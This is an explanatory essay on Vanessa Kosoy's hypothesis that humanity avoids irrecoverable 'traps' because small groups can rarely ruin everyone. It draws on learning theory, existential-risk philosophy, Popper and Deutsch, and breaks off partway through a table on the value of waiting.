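# Whether a few actors can steer a whole civilisation into an irrecoverable trap

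## What a trap is, and how humanity can be treated as one learner

A trap is a condition from which humanity would never recover. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning, suggested that humanity has avoided traps mainly because it is hard for one person or a small group to lead everyone into one, and because large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once.

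The question belongs partly to learning theory and partly to the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's entire future. A "small group" can be anything from one person to the leadership of a government or company, as long as it is tiny compared with humanity and acts without general consent. Most of the other terms come from learning theory.

### Learning and regret

Suppose a woman moves to a town with twenty restaurants and eats lunch in one of them every day. She is a *learner* because she does not know the town yet and adjusts to what she finds. Her *environment* is the town, meaning whatever follows from each choice she can make. Her *policy* is her rule for deciding where to eat, given every lunch so far. She is *exploring* when she tries a new restaurant at least partly to find out what it is like.

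Each lunch gets a score from 0 to 10, and the best restaurant reliably earns a 10. Her *regret* is what she loses compared with somebody who knew the town from the first day. If she settles for the first decent place, a 7, she loses 3 points a day, or 3,000 after a thousand days, and the total keeps growing at the same rate. If she tries all twenty once and then sticks to the best, she loses at most 190 points on the other nineteen and nothing after that. Over a thousand days that is under a fifth of a point per day, and the average keeps falling. This second kind of regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than time. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, treats sublinear regret as the formal meaning of "the learner learns its environment".

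Now suppose the owner of one of the twenty restaurants has unknowingly put a lethal mushroom on the menu. Trying every restaurant once, which used to be the better policy, now kills her within twenty days, and she loses 10 points for every day she would otherwise have lived. Her regret again grows in a straight line, and more steeply than if she had never explored.

### Two definitions of a trap

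That lunch led her into a trap. The simplest definition of a *trap* is a set of states that a learner cannot leave. Death fits this definition, but so does too much else. By the second law of thermodynamics, disorder in a closed system does not on the whole decrease, so a great many physical changes, such as the burning of a log, run only one way. This process ends in the heat death of the universe, a state with no usable energy, which no learner could leave.

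Nothing avoids heat death either, so the simple definition fails. A learner who ends there has made no mistake, because a perfectly informed one would have ended there too. The philosopher Greaves (2023) argues the same about extinction in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out at some point, if only for thermodynamic reasons, so the catastrophe would be to die out early.

Kosoy therefore defines a trap by what an action costs: it is an action that loses a substantial fraction of long-term value. The 2019 paper has an exact version. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a learner gives to each round relative to the one before it. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the learner looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Write V(s, γ) for the most value the learner can get starting from state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q(s, a, γ) for the most it can get if it begins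 by taking action a. The action is safe when, as γ approaches 1,

lim Q(s, a, γ) = lim V(s, γ)

and it enters a trap when the left side is smaller. A merely bad lunch passes this test. It spoils one round, and one round's share of the total is 1 − γ, which shrinks to nothing as the learner looks further ahead. The mushroom fails it, since every later round goes too.

Heat death becomes a problem again when we take the limit. If every course of action ends in the same dead state, then over an endless future all actions have the same value and nothing counts as a trap, not even the mushroom. Kosoy avoids this by fixing a finite horizon, but "trap" then becomes a matter of degree and depends on the horizon chosen. An injury that takes a year to heal takes up all of a six-month horizon but only about 2 percent of a fifty-year one. A longer horizon can also make an action look worse. Draining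 an aquifer that will last two more centuries looks harmless over fifty years but may look ruinous over a thousand. Asking about humanity's whole future means using a very long horizon, over which most of the disasters in history books are temporary, like the injury.

### The two buttons

Even a clever learner cannot always avoid traps, as a small example from Kosoy shows. A learner faces two buttons, one leading to Heaven and the other to Hell, and can find out which is which only by pressing one. If it has pressed neither after a minute, it goes to Hell anyway.

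The learner could be in world X, where A leads to Heaven, or world Y, where B does. Heaven scores 1 and Hell scores 0. The two worlds look alike until the learner presses something, so no policy can behave differently in them before then. If a policy presses A with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, and otherwise presses neither, its expected score is *a* in X and *b* in Y. Since *a* + *b* cannot exceed 1, the policy scores one half or less in at least one of the worlds, whereas a learner that knew which world it was in would score 1 in either. Always pressing A scores 1 in X and 0 in Y, and tossing a coin scores one half in each. Caution does not help, because any chance of pressing neither lowers *a* + *b*.

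The clock rules out waiting as a safe third option, but the result holds without it. In the version Kosoy gives in the 2019 paper, one action gives 1 point per round for as long as the learner keeps choosing it, while the other leads to a state that gives 0 points forever. A second environment is the same but with the two actions swapped. The learner has no neutral move, its first choice may be fatal, and every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

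So anyone who expects learning to succeed has to assume something about the world. According to Kosoy, researchers commonly assume either that there are no traps or that learning comes in *episodes*. An episode is a bounded run, after which either the learner can start again or the scoring treats past damage as given. A third possible assumption is that the learner already knows something about where the traps are.

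A learner can also give up the guarantee. If it thinks X is three times as likely as Y, it can sensibly press A and accept a one-in-four chance of Hell. But this does not explain why a learner would repeatedly do well in the world it actually inhabits, which is what needs explaining about humanity.

Kosoy also considers a version of the panel in which a fair coin, tossed inside the world, decides which button leads to Heaven. There is now one world instead of two, and even a learner that knows everything about how it works can expect to score only one half. Regret is zero whichever button the learner presses, so neither press is a trap, even though Hell is just as bad as before. By this definition, ruin counts as a trap only when better knowledge of the world would have prevented it. Whether bad luck qualifies therefore depends on where one draws the line between ignorance and real chance,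 which is hard to do for events such as wars or epidemics.

Even a small chance of ruin makes regret linear if it stays fixed. Suppose a policy has a fixed chance *p* of falling into a trap early on, and a trapped learner loses 1 point per round. Over *t* rounds, the expected regret is at least about *p* × *t*, however well the learner does everything else. With *p* at 1 percent, that is 10 points over a thousand rounds and 10,000 over a million. To avoid linear regret, the chance of ruin must shrink as the future at stake gets longer. If *p* is 1 divided by the square root of *t*, a learner facing a million rounds accepts a risk of one in a thousand, and its expected loss is 1,000 points instead of 10,000. The learner must therefore know in advance roughly how long a future is at stake. Kosoy's algorithm works this way, with settings that depend on how far ahead the learner is meant to plan.

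### Humanity as one learner

When the woman dies of the mushroom, her neighbours find out what was in the dish. The lunch was a trap for her, but for the town it was exploration that took a life and improved everyone else's policy.

The same holds for the species. Nobody is born knowing which mushrooms kill, and nobody could safely work it out alone, because a single mistake can be fatal. Children learn it from their parents, who learned it from others, and the original experiments happened so long ago that no one remembers who made them. Humanity as a whole fits the definition of a learner because it started out not knowing its world, and what it does changes with what happens to it. That is all Kosoy means by "learning", which requires no central mind or particular mechanism. Humanity's policy is whatever rule results from everyone's individual behaviour.

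One objection to treating humanity as one learner is that if each human life were an episode in a learning process, children would be born knowing what earlier lives had taught, as an algorithm keeps its settings from one run to the next. They are not, and history looks more like record-keeping and model-building than that kind of learning. Kosoy's reply, which seems fair, is that this takes the analogy too literally. Children learn existing knowledge far more easily than they could rediscover it, and what matters is how well the whole process performs.

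The word "value" is probably a weaker part of the analogy. A person can rank her own lunches, but humanity has no agreed scale for scoring its history, and regret can't be measured without one. The analogy is safest for outcomes that are terrible on nearly any scale, and even extinction does not quite meet that standard. Greaves points out that an early end to humanity is not clearly enormously bad on some theories of population ethics, and is less likely to count as bad at all on views that put reducing suffering far above increasing happiness. People who hold such views would probably still condemn a permanent worldwide tyranny.

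Treating humanity as one learner also raises the puzzle behind Kosoy's hypothesis, which is how humanity could avoid traps without anyone better informed to guide it. A small child explores recklessly and survives because its parents know where the dangers are, but humanity as a whole has no parent. Kosoy grants that human DNA contains some prior knowledge acquired through evolution, but that leaves the question of how evolution avoided traps, and the chain of better-informed predecessors has to end somewhere.

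### The ruin of some and the ruin of all

The neighbours could learn from the mushroom because they were still alive. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they threaten (one person, a local group or everyone) and whether those people could recover. A danger is "endurable" if they could, and "terminal" if it would annihilate them or cripple them irreversibly. A life sentence is terminal for one person. Genocide that wipes out a people, as Bostrom notes happened to several Indian nations, is terminal and local. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity, though terminal for many of the people and groups it persecuted.

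The destroyed nations were trapped in the full sense, and lessons learned elsewhere do not restore what they lost. Humanity as a whole was not trapped, because others remained who could act differently. When a danger is both global and terminal, no one is left who can. Bostrom calls such dangers existential risks and argues that they cannot be managed by trial and error, since the first error leaves no opportunity to learn. He also thinks human attitudes to risk are a poor guide to these dangers, because people formed them through survivable disasters such as epidemics, earthquakes and wars.

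An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second half of that definition covers cases in which people survive, for example as a small population that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation after a nuclear war. Defining "potential" as the best future still possible clearly gives the wrong answer in a case Greaves describes. A global dictatorship will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but there is a chance of around 1 percent that somebody overthrows it. Under that definition, the takeover has hardly reduced humanity's potential, because the best future could still follow an overthrow.

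Greaves prefers to use expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. On this approach, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. The fraction is measured against the value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy, and she suggests that "a large fraction" might mean 90 percent or 50 percent. Suppose the future's expected value is 100 units before the takeover, and the dictatorship yields roughly nothing unless it falls. After the takeover, the expected value is about 1 unit, a loss of 99 percent. Kosoy's definition of a trap is also based on lost value rather than the absence of an exit, so a state can be a trap even if there is a very small chance of escaping it.

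In another of Greaves's cases, the dictatorship is permanent but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else rationally keeps hoping and organises a resistance that cannot win. On her preferred account, the catastrophe happens when the dictators take over, even if everyone else learns only later that their rule is permanent. So humanity could be in a trap and have no evidence that it is.

A trap is different from an existential catastrophe. A single person or town can fall into a trap, while an existential catastrophe happens to humanity as a whole, whatever its cause. An asteroid that nobody could have deflected would be an existential catastrophe but not a trap, because even a perfectly informed humanity would have died. The two overlap when human choices cause the catastrophe.

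### Three routes

A small group might bring about a trap through destruction. Bostrom gives the example of an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time before it kills, made by "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic". Malice is not essential. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. The strain does not affect humans. A group could cause a trap this way without the rest of humanity's cooperation, as long as nobody stopped it.

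It might instead do so by *seizing control*, as in the dictatorships Greaves describes. Most people may survive and go on working under rulers they cannot remove. Whether humanity can recover depends almost entirely on how long the rulers last, since it can recover from a regime that falls after ten years.

Or the group might *start something others must follow*, by making a move that leaves its rivals worse off unless they copy it. An arms race is the standard case. Each side does better by building more weapons whatever the other side does, so both build, and they can end up in a war that neither wanted. Bostrom observes that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it. The small group takes only the first step. The others then adopt the same dangerous policy at the same time, without any agreement, because each fears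 being the one that didn't.

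## The view that the world is forgiving

None of these routes has yet led humanity into a trap, and Kosoy offers a hypothesis to explain why. She suggests that our environment happens to be fairly favourable, in that a small group can hardly trap everyone and many people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. She adds that humanity knows this on some level.

The hypothesis is attractive mainly because neither clause assumes that people are careful, clever or kind, and in every century many people have been none of these.

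### Why it takes both clauses

The first clause limits how far the damage from one person's choices can spread. A man who burns down his house while experimenting with a new stove may kill his family and destroy the rest of the street, but he won't harm people in the next country.

The second clause covers practices that are harmless when one household adopts them but ruinous when every household does. Suppose an island has a thousand households and one forest. Each year, every household has a 1 percent chance of taking up, for that year, a new trade that burns a great deal of timber. The forest can recover unless at least 300 households do this in the same year. If the households decide independently, about ten take up the trade in a typical year and very seldom more than twenty, so the forest is safe over any period people could care about. If all thousand instead copy one admired household,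 which has the same 1 percent chance, the average is still ten households a year, but all thousand take up the trade together about once a century. The chance that the forest disappears within a century is then 63 percent.

The word "unusual" in Kosoy's description of the policy matters, because mass imitation is dangerous mainly when people imitate something new. Everyone on the island also cooks over a fire every day, and the forest can withstand this, because earlier generations did the same and the trees grew back.

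### Each life as an episode

From the two clauses Kosoy concludes that human history is very roughly like learning in episodes, with each human life as one episode.

After each episode, either the world returns to its starting state or the damage remains and the learner is scored against the best it could still do. Kosoy points out that in the second case a learner can fall into a trap and still have sublinear regret. If it burns down its house in the third episode, it starts the fourth without a house, and it scores well if it does the best it can from there.

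That sort of scoring is no reassurance about a civilisation. The comparison with history explains something only if each new life begins in a world that earlier people's mistakes have not made much worse. The two clauses are reasons to expect this. The return does not have to be exact, but any remaining damage has to heal. If every generation permanently destroyed 1 percent of what humanity could still achieve, no single generation would do much harm, but only about 37 percent would be left after a hundred generations.

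### Parents, culture and evolution

In an earlier remark, Kosoy listed other things besides parents that keep one person's exploration safe. The universe is regular, so simple expectations usually hold, and people have inborn instincts, probably including a sense of how objects move and collide. Later in life, people can draw on much of what civilisation has learned. Kosoy compares the guidance of parents and culture to a *mentor* (she says "advisor"), a more knowledgeable party that a learner can let make risky choices.

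The mentor can be mediocre, because Kosoy assumes only that it never enters a trap and has at least some small chance of taking the best long-term action. Ordinary customs come fairly close to this, since most are mediocre and few are fatal. A learner that always deferred to such a mentor might stay mediocre forever, so Kosoy's algorithm defers only when it cannot yet tell that an action is safe. The number of deferrals grows as the fourth root of how far ahead the learner plans, so planning ten thousand times further ahead requires only about ten times as many.

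Humanity as a whole had no mentor. Kosoy argues that it did not need one because the world itself was safe enough, and she makes the same argument about evolution. Over billions of years, mutation has produced an enormous number of new gene sequences, and none of them has destroyed all life. She struggles to think of any explanation except that causing a lot of destruction is hard.

This is probably her best piece of evidence, because nobody can put it down to foresight. Mutations happen without regard to their consequences, so if the world were full of traps that a blind change could spring, one of them should have done so by now. (That nobody would be here to notice if one had is a separate problem, which affects every argument from survival.)

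But the evidence is weaker for humans than for life in general. Kosoy's main critic in the 2018 discussion, who holds that humans avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning, pointed out that most species have gone extinct. The critic also would not accept the death of 99 percent of humans, even if the survivors might rebuild. Evolution's record suggests that life is hard to wipe out, but any particular species could still be easy to wipe out. Mutations are also small, undirected steps, whereas people can combine many deliberate steps towards one end, so life's resilience to mutations might not extend to planned changes.

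### A sequence of stronger learners

Kosoy speculated about a more careful version of the hypothesis that allows for this difference. She describes a sequence of learners, beginning with evolution, then humanity, then the individual or small group, and perhaps artificial general intelligence after that. Each inherits what the one before it learned and applies more *optimisation pressure*, meaning it searches harder and more effectively for ways to get a particular result.

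Call the first learner A₀, and suppose that in any year it has a chance of at most ε₀ of falling into a trap. It runs for T₀ years, where ε₀ × T₀ is much smaller than 1, so it very probably avoids traps for that whole period. Then a stronger learner, A₁, takes over with everything A₀ observed. Given that knowledge, its yearly chance of falling into a trap is at most some small ε₁. The same holds for A₂ and each learner after it. Each learner must therefore run long enough to gather the knowledge its successor needs, but not so long that its total risk becomes large.

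The figures below are invented.

| Learner | Yearly chance of a trap | Years | Chance × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| Second | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 0.05 |
| Third | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to a hazard of 0.25, so the chance of getting through all three stages is e^−0.25, or about 78 percent. The third learner takes as much risk in a century as the first did in a hundred thousand years. If it stayed for a thousand years instead of a hundred, the chance of getting through all three stages would drop to about 32 percent.

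Whether the second learner inherits the first one's lessons matters even more. If it inherited none of them, and its yearly risk were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, its five hundred years would add 5 to the total hazard. The chance of getting through all three stages would then be about half a percent.

Kosoy allows the sequence to be infinite, so a small hazard at each stage is not enough to make survival likely. With a hazard of 0.1 at every stage, the chance of surviving fifty stages is less than 1 percent. The hazards would have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small. If they start at 0.1 and halve at each stage, their sum never exceeds 0.2, which leaves an 82 percent chance of surviving however many stages there are.

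Kosoy's example of the condition is nuclear war. People know that starting one is a bad idea without having to try it, because they learned enough at earlier stages. She wants to describe a world in which people consistently gain the knowledge they need to deal with a trap before they reach it. She suggests that such a world might have levels. A learner could study the early levels safely, and the later levels would contain only traps that it could predict from the early ones. Physics has something like this structure, since people could learn a great deal about the large-scale world without knowing what matter is ultimately made of.

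### Believing that the world is forgiving

Kosoy also hypothesises that humanity knows, on some level, that its environment is favourable. This matters because a learner that believed the opposite would learn very little. Suppose it thinks that lifting its left arm might well send it to Hell. It never lifts the arm, so it never discovers that nothing would have happened. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia". A Bayesian learner starts with probabilities and revises them in the light of evidence, but this one avoids the evidence it would need to correct its belief.

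The first people to experiment with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably did not know enough physics to be sure they would not destroy the world. They went ahead anyway, and they had few other ways to find out. Kosoy suspects a certain optimism is part of what we mean by rationality, and she thinks this optimism has a good track record.

She tried to build this optimism into a learner's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to different possible worlds before it has seen anything. We start from an impartial prior and work out the regret the learner would have in each world if it acted on its beliefs and made occasional mistakes. We then divide each world's probability by a fixed factor for every unit of regret, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting *optimistic prior* favours worlds where the learner can do well.

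The formula has two settings. One determines how heavily regret counts against a world, and so how optimistic the learner is about being able to learn. The other determines how many mistakes the learner makes in the calculation. If the learner makes many, worlds where a single mistake is fatal lose most of their probability.

The procedure is circular, since the learner's beliefs determine how it acts, its actions determine its regret, and its regret determines what it should believe. Kosoy therefore looks for a prior that the procedure leaves unchanged. She compares this to a cooperative game in which one player chooses the world, the other chooses the policy, and both want regret to be low.

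The two-button example shows how this can go wrong. Button A leads to Heaven in world X and to Hell in world Y, and nothing distinguishes the worlds until the learner presses a button. A learner that leans towards X presses A, which gives it a regret of 0 in X and 1 in Y. If we ignore mistakes and let one unit of regret divide a world's probability by 50, the procedure then assigns 98 percent to X and 2 percent to Y, which seems to justify the learner's leaning. But a learner that leaned towards Y would end up with 98 percent for Y by the same reasoning. Kosoy says that a learner must rule out at least one of these worlds to have any guarantee. The formula very nearly does that, but it gives no reason to think that the world it nearly rules out is the false one.

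Kosoy's critic called the formula a hack because a learner that used it would assume the world was good to it in general, "in a magical fashion", instead of in the specific ways it had reason to expect. The critic compared this to assuming that things magically end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity. The button case supports this criticism. Kosoy had presented the formula as a possible starting point and said its details needed more thought.

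### Why mistakes are usually repairable

The critic then gave specific reasons why traps are often avoidable in this universe, several of which concern how far effects spread. Physical laws are local, and most effects of an action fade after a while, often into heat. The critic counts even the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance eventually changes the weather, as support. Since nobody can predict what the disturbance will do, we can treat it statistically, as we treat heat. Larger events fade in a similar way. An earthquake has countless immediate effects, but its long-term importance depends mostly on how much it disrupted work and harmed people's health.

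Other features of the world let people learn from mistakes made elsewhere. The laws of physics are the same everywhere and at all times, so what poisons people in one valley will poison them in the next. Small things also often behave like large ones. A city works in many of the same ways as a nation, so a nation can learn from what happens when one of its cities tries a new law.

Social life also helps with repair. When many similar agents try different strategies, those that succeed can take over the resources of those that fail. Agents whose interests agree with their neighbours' can usually expect help, as children can from their parents.

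Kosoy sums up the features involving locality, fading effects and many agents by calling the world *effectively reversible*. She means that humanity as a whole can in practice repair its mistakes, as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power. Burning a log is physically irreversible, but another tree can grow because the sun, as Kosoy points out, is a reliable long-term source of usable energy. Her view would also allow for permanent changes, provided that they stay in one place and there is plenty of space elsewhere.

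This view depends heavily on the condition about optimisation power. Kosoy suggests measuring this power by how far a policy departs from some baseline, and perhaps also by how much computation it requires. Suppose the baseline is customary behaviour, which has a one-in-a-million chance per year of leading to a trap. If a new policy makes no course of events more than a hundred times as likely as custom does, its own chance of leading to a trap is at most 1 in 10,000. There is no useful limit of this kind for a policy that aims at something custom would almost never produce.

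Some systems, such as computers, don't fit this picture because a small change can have a large and entirely predictable effect. The critic observes that such systems usually exist because somebody builds and maintains them, so at least some agents understand how they work. Kosoy thought this might extend the argument beyond effective reversibility, but she did not know how to make it precise or whether it was justified.

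She also suggested that many relationships in nature may be smooth in a strong mathematical sense, so that their behaviour in one region determines their behaviour everywhere. A computer program with an "if" in it, by contrast, might do nothing unusual for every input up to a million and then delete everything, and no amount of testing below a million would reveal this. Small trials are a good guide to large ones only where there are few such thresholds.

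### A hundred villages

A hypothetical example combines these features. A hundred villages lie in separate valleys, where a hundred kinds of plant grow that nobody has eaten. Three of the plants are deadly. Each village tries a different plant, and by the end of the season the three villages that ate the deadly ones have died out. Travellers carry the news to the other ninety-seven villages, where people learn which of the hundred plants are safe. In time, families from crowded valleys resettle the empty ones. The hundred villages as a group could repair the loss, even though three of them fell into a trap.

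Suppose instead that all the villagers meet for a feast once a year and try one new plant together. Any single feast is probably safe, and they have a 73 percent chance of surviving the first ten, but they are certain to die if they work through the whole list. The plants are as dangerous as before. The only change is that everybody now explores the same thing at once, which Kosoy describes as rare in the second clause.

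The first clause matters when harm can spread. Suppose the three deadly plants are harmless, but another plant carries a blight that spreads from valley to valley and kills every crop. One village can then starve all the others, whatever they do. The separate experiments that protected the villages from poison make things worse here, because with a hundred plants under trial, somebody grows the blighted one in the first season. If the villages had tried one plant a year together, they would have taken about fifty years on average to reach it.

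### Later work and Kosoy's own doubts

In 2023 Kosoy still listed traps among the open problems of her research. One difficulty is that finding the best plan when some actions may be traps is computationally intractable in a strong sense, even for a learner choosing among a few small worlds without randomness. Another is that it is unclear what successful learning should mean in worlds with traps. She also noted that traps are an especially acute problem when several agents interact, because agents remember their dealings with one another, and those dealings are irreversible if nobody can erase the memories. The idea of effective reversibility therefore applies less well to broken promises than to physical changes such as burned logs.

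One of her proposed approaches, the *expanding safety envelope*, resembles the layered condition in that the learner discovers new safe actions step by step. Its main limitation is that a learner that must consider a rich range of possible worlds can, at best, identify these actions approximately. Another relies on the fact that running a computer program seldom does irreversible harm. A learner could experiment freely with calculations, where the environment is forgiving, and use the results to plan its behaviour in the outside world, where mistakes may be permanent.

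*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* sketches a theorem about why such environments would produce learners. If a world is too complex for any finite description, but a policy with a finite description does as well there as possible in the long run, then that policy must do equally well in infinitely many other worlds. If it suited only this world, the policy and the scoring rule together would identify the world, and so would be a finite description of it. A process that selects successful policies in such a world therefore ends up with a learner rather than a fixed routine that fits only one world. The sketch works only if a finite description can cover all the traps in the world, and Kosoy leaves open what happens otherwise.

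Kosoy's most serious doubt is that the layered condition may be trivial. In any collection of worlds where some learner succeeds, that learner can serve as the first in the sequence, and since by assumption it stays out of traps, the condition holds automatically. To say that humanity survived because its world meets the condition might then mean only that humanity survived because its world was one in which it could learn. She thinks the idea becomes more interesting if the first learner is limited, for example in how much computation it can use. The argument from evolution has an advantage here, because blind mutation is about as simple as a starting point can be, and we can observe that it has not ended life.

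Kosoy's other doubt is about the future. If humanity has been safe because small groups could do little harm, it becomes less safe as they become able to do more. She remarked in 2018 that her hypothesis does not bode well for humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI, though she later described this as very speculative. Even when she remarked earlier that an individual can hardly do irreparable damage to all of humanity, she said only that this had been true for most of human history.

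## The view that foresight keeps humanity out of traps

A more hopeful explanation, held by Kosoy's main critic in the 2018 discussion, is that people foresee many traps and avoid them. (The critic was probably the researcher Jessica Taylor, whom Kosoy credits for another part of the exchange.) One of the critic's examples was mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power doesn't attack because it expects the other to destroy it in return. Another was the world's response to CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. If the critic is right, the growing power of small groups is less alarming than Kosoy's hypothesis suggests, as long as understanding grows too.

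### Thinking and learning

The critic argued that trial and error could never have prevented nuclear war, because fully exploring humanity's present situation would require starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. In the critic's view, keeping the peace takes continual mental effort. Kosoy did not dispute this, since nuclear war was her own example of a danger that people understand without trying it. But the critic thought learning theory described only a fragment of the reasoning, because learned principles of thinking carry over to new cases better than the theory can prove.

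A player can learn how often a slot machine pays only by playing it. Trial and error is reasonable when the player risks only small change, but it is a terrible way to explore a place where one mistake is fatal. Researchers who train simple learning systems on video games full of sudden deaths normally give them unlimited lives.

A traveller who meets lava for the first time can do better than the slot-machine player. The lava glows and gives off heat, like the campfire that once burned her hand, so she guesses it is some kind of fire. She throws a twig onto it from a safe distance and watches the twig burn. She now has good evidence that lava would kill her.

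Her reasoning works because lava resembles something she has already survived. If an odourless, poisonous gas had collected in the same valley, she might have walked into it. So foresight also depends on a fairly favourable world, but one where dangers come with clues, whereas Kosoy's hypothesis requires damage to stay limited.

### A 5 percent chance that war is good

Kosoy pointed out that existing learning algorithms do not have to try everything either. Her example was *posterior sampling*, in which the learner assigns a probability to each world it might be in. At the start of each round, it draws one of these worlds at random, according to the probabilities, and acts as if that world were real. It then updates the probabilities based on what happened. If the learner is sure that an action is bad, it never draws a world in which that action is good, and so never tries it.

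The critic replied with the case of an uncertain learner that gives a 5 percent chance to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good for the world, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. The learner will draw that hypothesis in 5 percent of its rounds and start a war each time. Within fourteen rounds, at least one war is more likely than not.

When posterior sampling draws the 5 percent hypothesis, it spends a whole round ignoring the 95 percent chance that the hypothesis is false. A learner with the same beliefs could behave much more sensibly by weighing both possibilities. It would start a war only if the benefit under the hypothesis were more than nineteen times as large as the harm if the hypothesis were false.

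Kosoy answered that a good learner would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or at least assign it a much lower probability. The learner initially believes that war is probably bad, so it starts with a mostly peaceful policy. That policy would lose value quickly if war were good, but very little if war were bad. Kosoy's learner favours the hypothesis under which its own policy does well, so it keeps the anti-war hypothesis and stays at peace.

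She suggested that this might be formalised as a search for beliefs that some procedure leaves unchanged, and her optimistic prior is one such procedure. Suppose the wrong choice between war and peace produces one unit of regret, and each unit divides a hypothesis's probability by 50, as in the two-button example. The initial policy starts a war 5 percent of the time, so its expected regret is 0.05 if war is bad and 0.95 if war is good. Applying the procedure once cuts the probability of the pro-war hypothesis from 5 percent to about 0.16 percent, and repeating it until nothing changes leaves about 0.1 percent. A learner that still chose by random draw would then take nearly 700 rounds, instead of fourteen, to reach an even chance of having started a war.

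That is a large improvement, but the learner has received no evidence about war. As with the two buttons, the procedure only strengthens the learner's initial leaning. The reply therefore works only if the learner's first beliefs are roughly right, and a theory of foresight has to explain where those beliefs come from.

### Guarantees and good judgement

The critic wanted to give up *asymptotic optimality*, the guarantee that a learner eventually acts as well as possible from whatever position it has reached. Instead, a learner would start from fixed beliefs, weigh up the consequences and accept that it might do badly in some worlds. The critic thought asymptotic optimality suited limited problems but not steering a civilisation, and doubted that anything that achieved it would both be useful and have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes.

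Kosoy wanted some guarantee for two reasons. Exact planning is intractable, so a learner would have to approximate it, and she suspected that even approximation is feasible only in certain kinds of world, such as those without traps. She also thought that if a method does well only on average, its success in this world looks like a coincidence.

The critic answered the second point by saying that evolution selects the starting beliefs that work from among many sets, but conceded that this doesn't explain why any simple set of beliefs works well in our world at all. The critic tried to explain that with the features of physics and social life listed in the previous section. The two positions now seem closer than they did at first, since both say that intelligence succeeds because the world has a helpful structure. They still differ over how much a learner can safely assume. The critic did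 not object to studying worlds where learners always find out about a trap before they reach it, but expected that the real world is not one of them. Kosoy kept to her programme, and her *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (2023) describes its overall spirit as similar to that of 2018.

### Popper and Deutsch on correcting mistakes

The philosopher Karl Popper described thinking as a kind of trial and error. In a 1977 lecture, *Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind*, he said that we can let our theories die in our stead. An animal with a false belief about a cliff may fall off it, but a person can put the belief into words, let other people criticise it and abandon it before acting on it.

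Popper applied the same idea to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which argues against rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint. He recommended piecemeal reform, changing one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance, and starting with the worst evils. If one reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can adjust the reform fairly easily. Someone who changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result. A project of that size also needs a strong central government run by a few people, who will find it hard to tolerate complaints and so will not hear about their mistakes.

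Popper thought the important political question was how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. An open society can choose a disastrous policy as easily as any other society, but its citizens can criticise the policy and vote out the people responsible.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch builds on Popper. He claims that problems are inevitable, because nobody can foresee what new knowledge will bring, but that they can be solved. In his view, anything the laws of physics allow can be done by somebody who knows how, so all evils come from a lack of knowledge. A character in one of the book's dialogues wonders whether all other moral rules follow from the rule never to destroy the means of correcting mistakes.

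Breaking that rule is very close to falling into a trap. A society can recover from most errors as long as it can still find and fix them. Once it loses that ability, it must live with the errors it has already made and all those it makes later.

Deutsch's view does not fit perfectly with Kosoy's definition, which is based on lost value. Suppose a civilisation uses up an irreplaceable fuel and so loses half of what it could have achieved, but keeps its laboratories and free press. By Kosoy's definition this is a trap, whereas Deutsch would probably expect the civilisation to find a substitute. Now suppose that rulers happen to choose the best possible policies and then ban all criticism forever. In theory, no value has been lost. Deutsch could reply that no one can know the policies are best, and that a problem will eventually arise which nobody is free to solve.

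Neither Popper nor Deutsch had much faith in foresight in the ordinary sense. Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends on the future growth of knowledge, which is itself unpredictable. Both relied on people noticing and correcting mistakes, which requires survivors who are free to act. Piecemeal reform is safe because a failed reform does limited damage, and Kosoy's hypothesis is that this is true of the world in general. Where a mistake could do unlimited damage, people can correct only the errors in their theories, and they have to do so before acting.

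The mathematician John von Neumann ran into the same difficulty in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) quotes at length. He thought that useful and dangerous techniques lie too close together to be separated, so no general cure is possible. He put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and thought humanity's survival of earlier tests gave some reason for it. People can survive many wrong decisions if they can repair them. But if every mistake is fatal and people get one decision in a thousand wrong, they have only a 61 percent chance of getting through five hundred decisions.

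### The value of waiting

When a step cannot be undone, it makes sense to find out more before taking it, and in the 1970s economists worked out what this is worth. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land irreversibly when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Preserving the land has an extra value, called *option value*, because the owner can still choose to develop it once more is known. This is true even if the owner does not mind risk. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry (1974) similarly concluded that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

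Suppose a project has a 95 percent chance of being safe and gaining 10, and a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and losing 100. Waiting until it is known whether the project is safe would reduce the gain to 9.

| Choice | If safe (95%) | If dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
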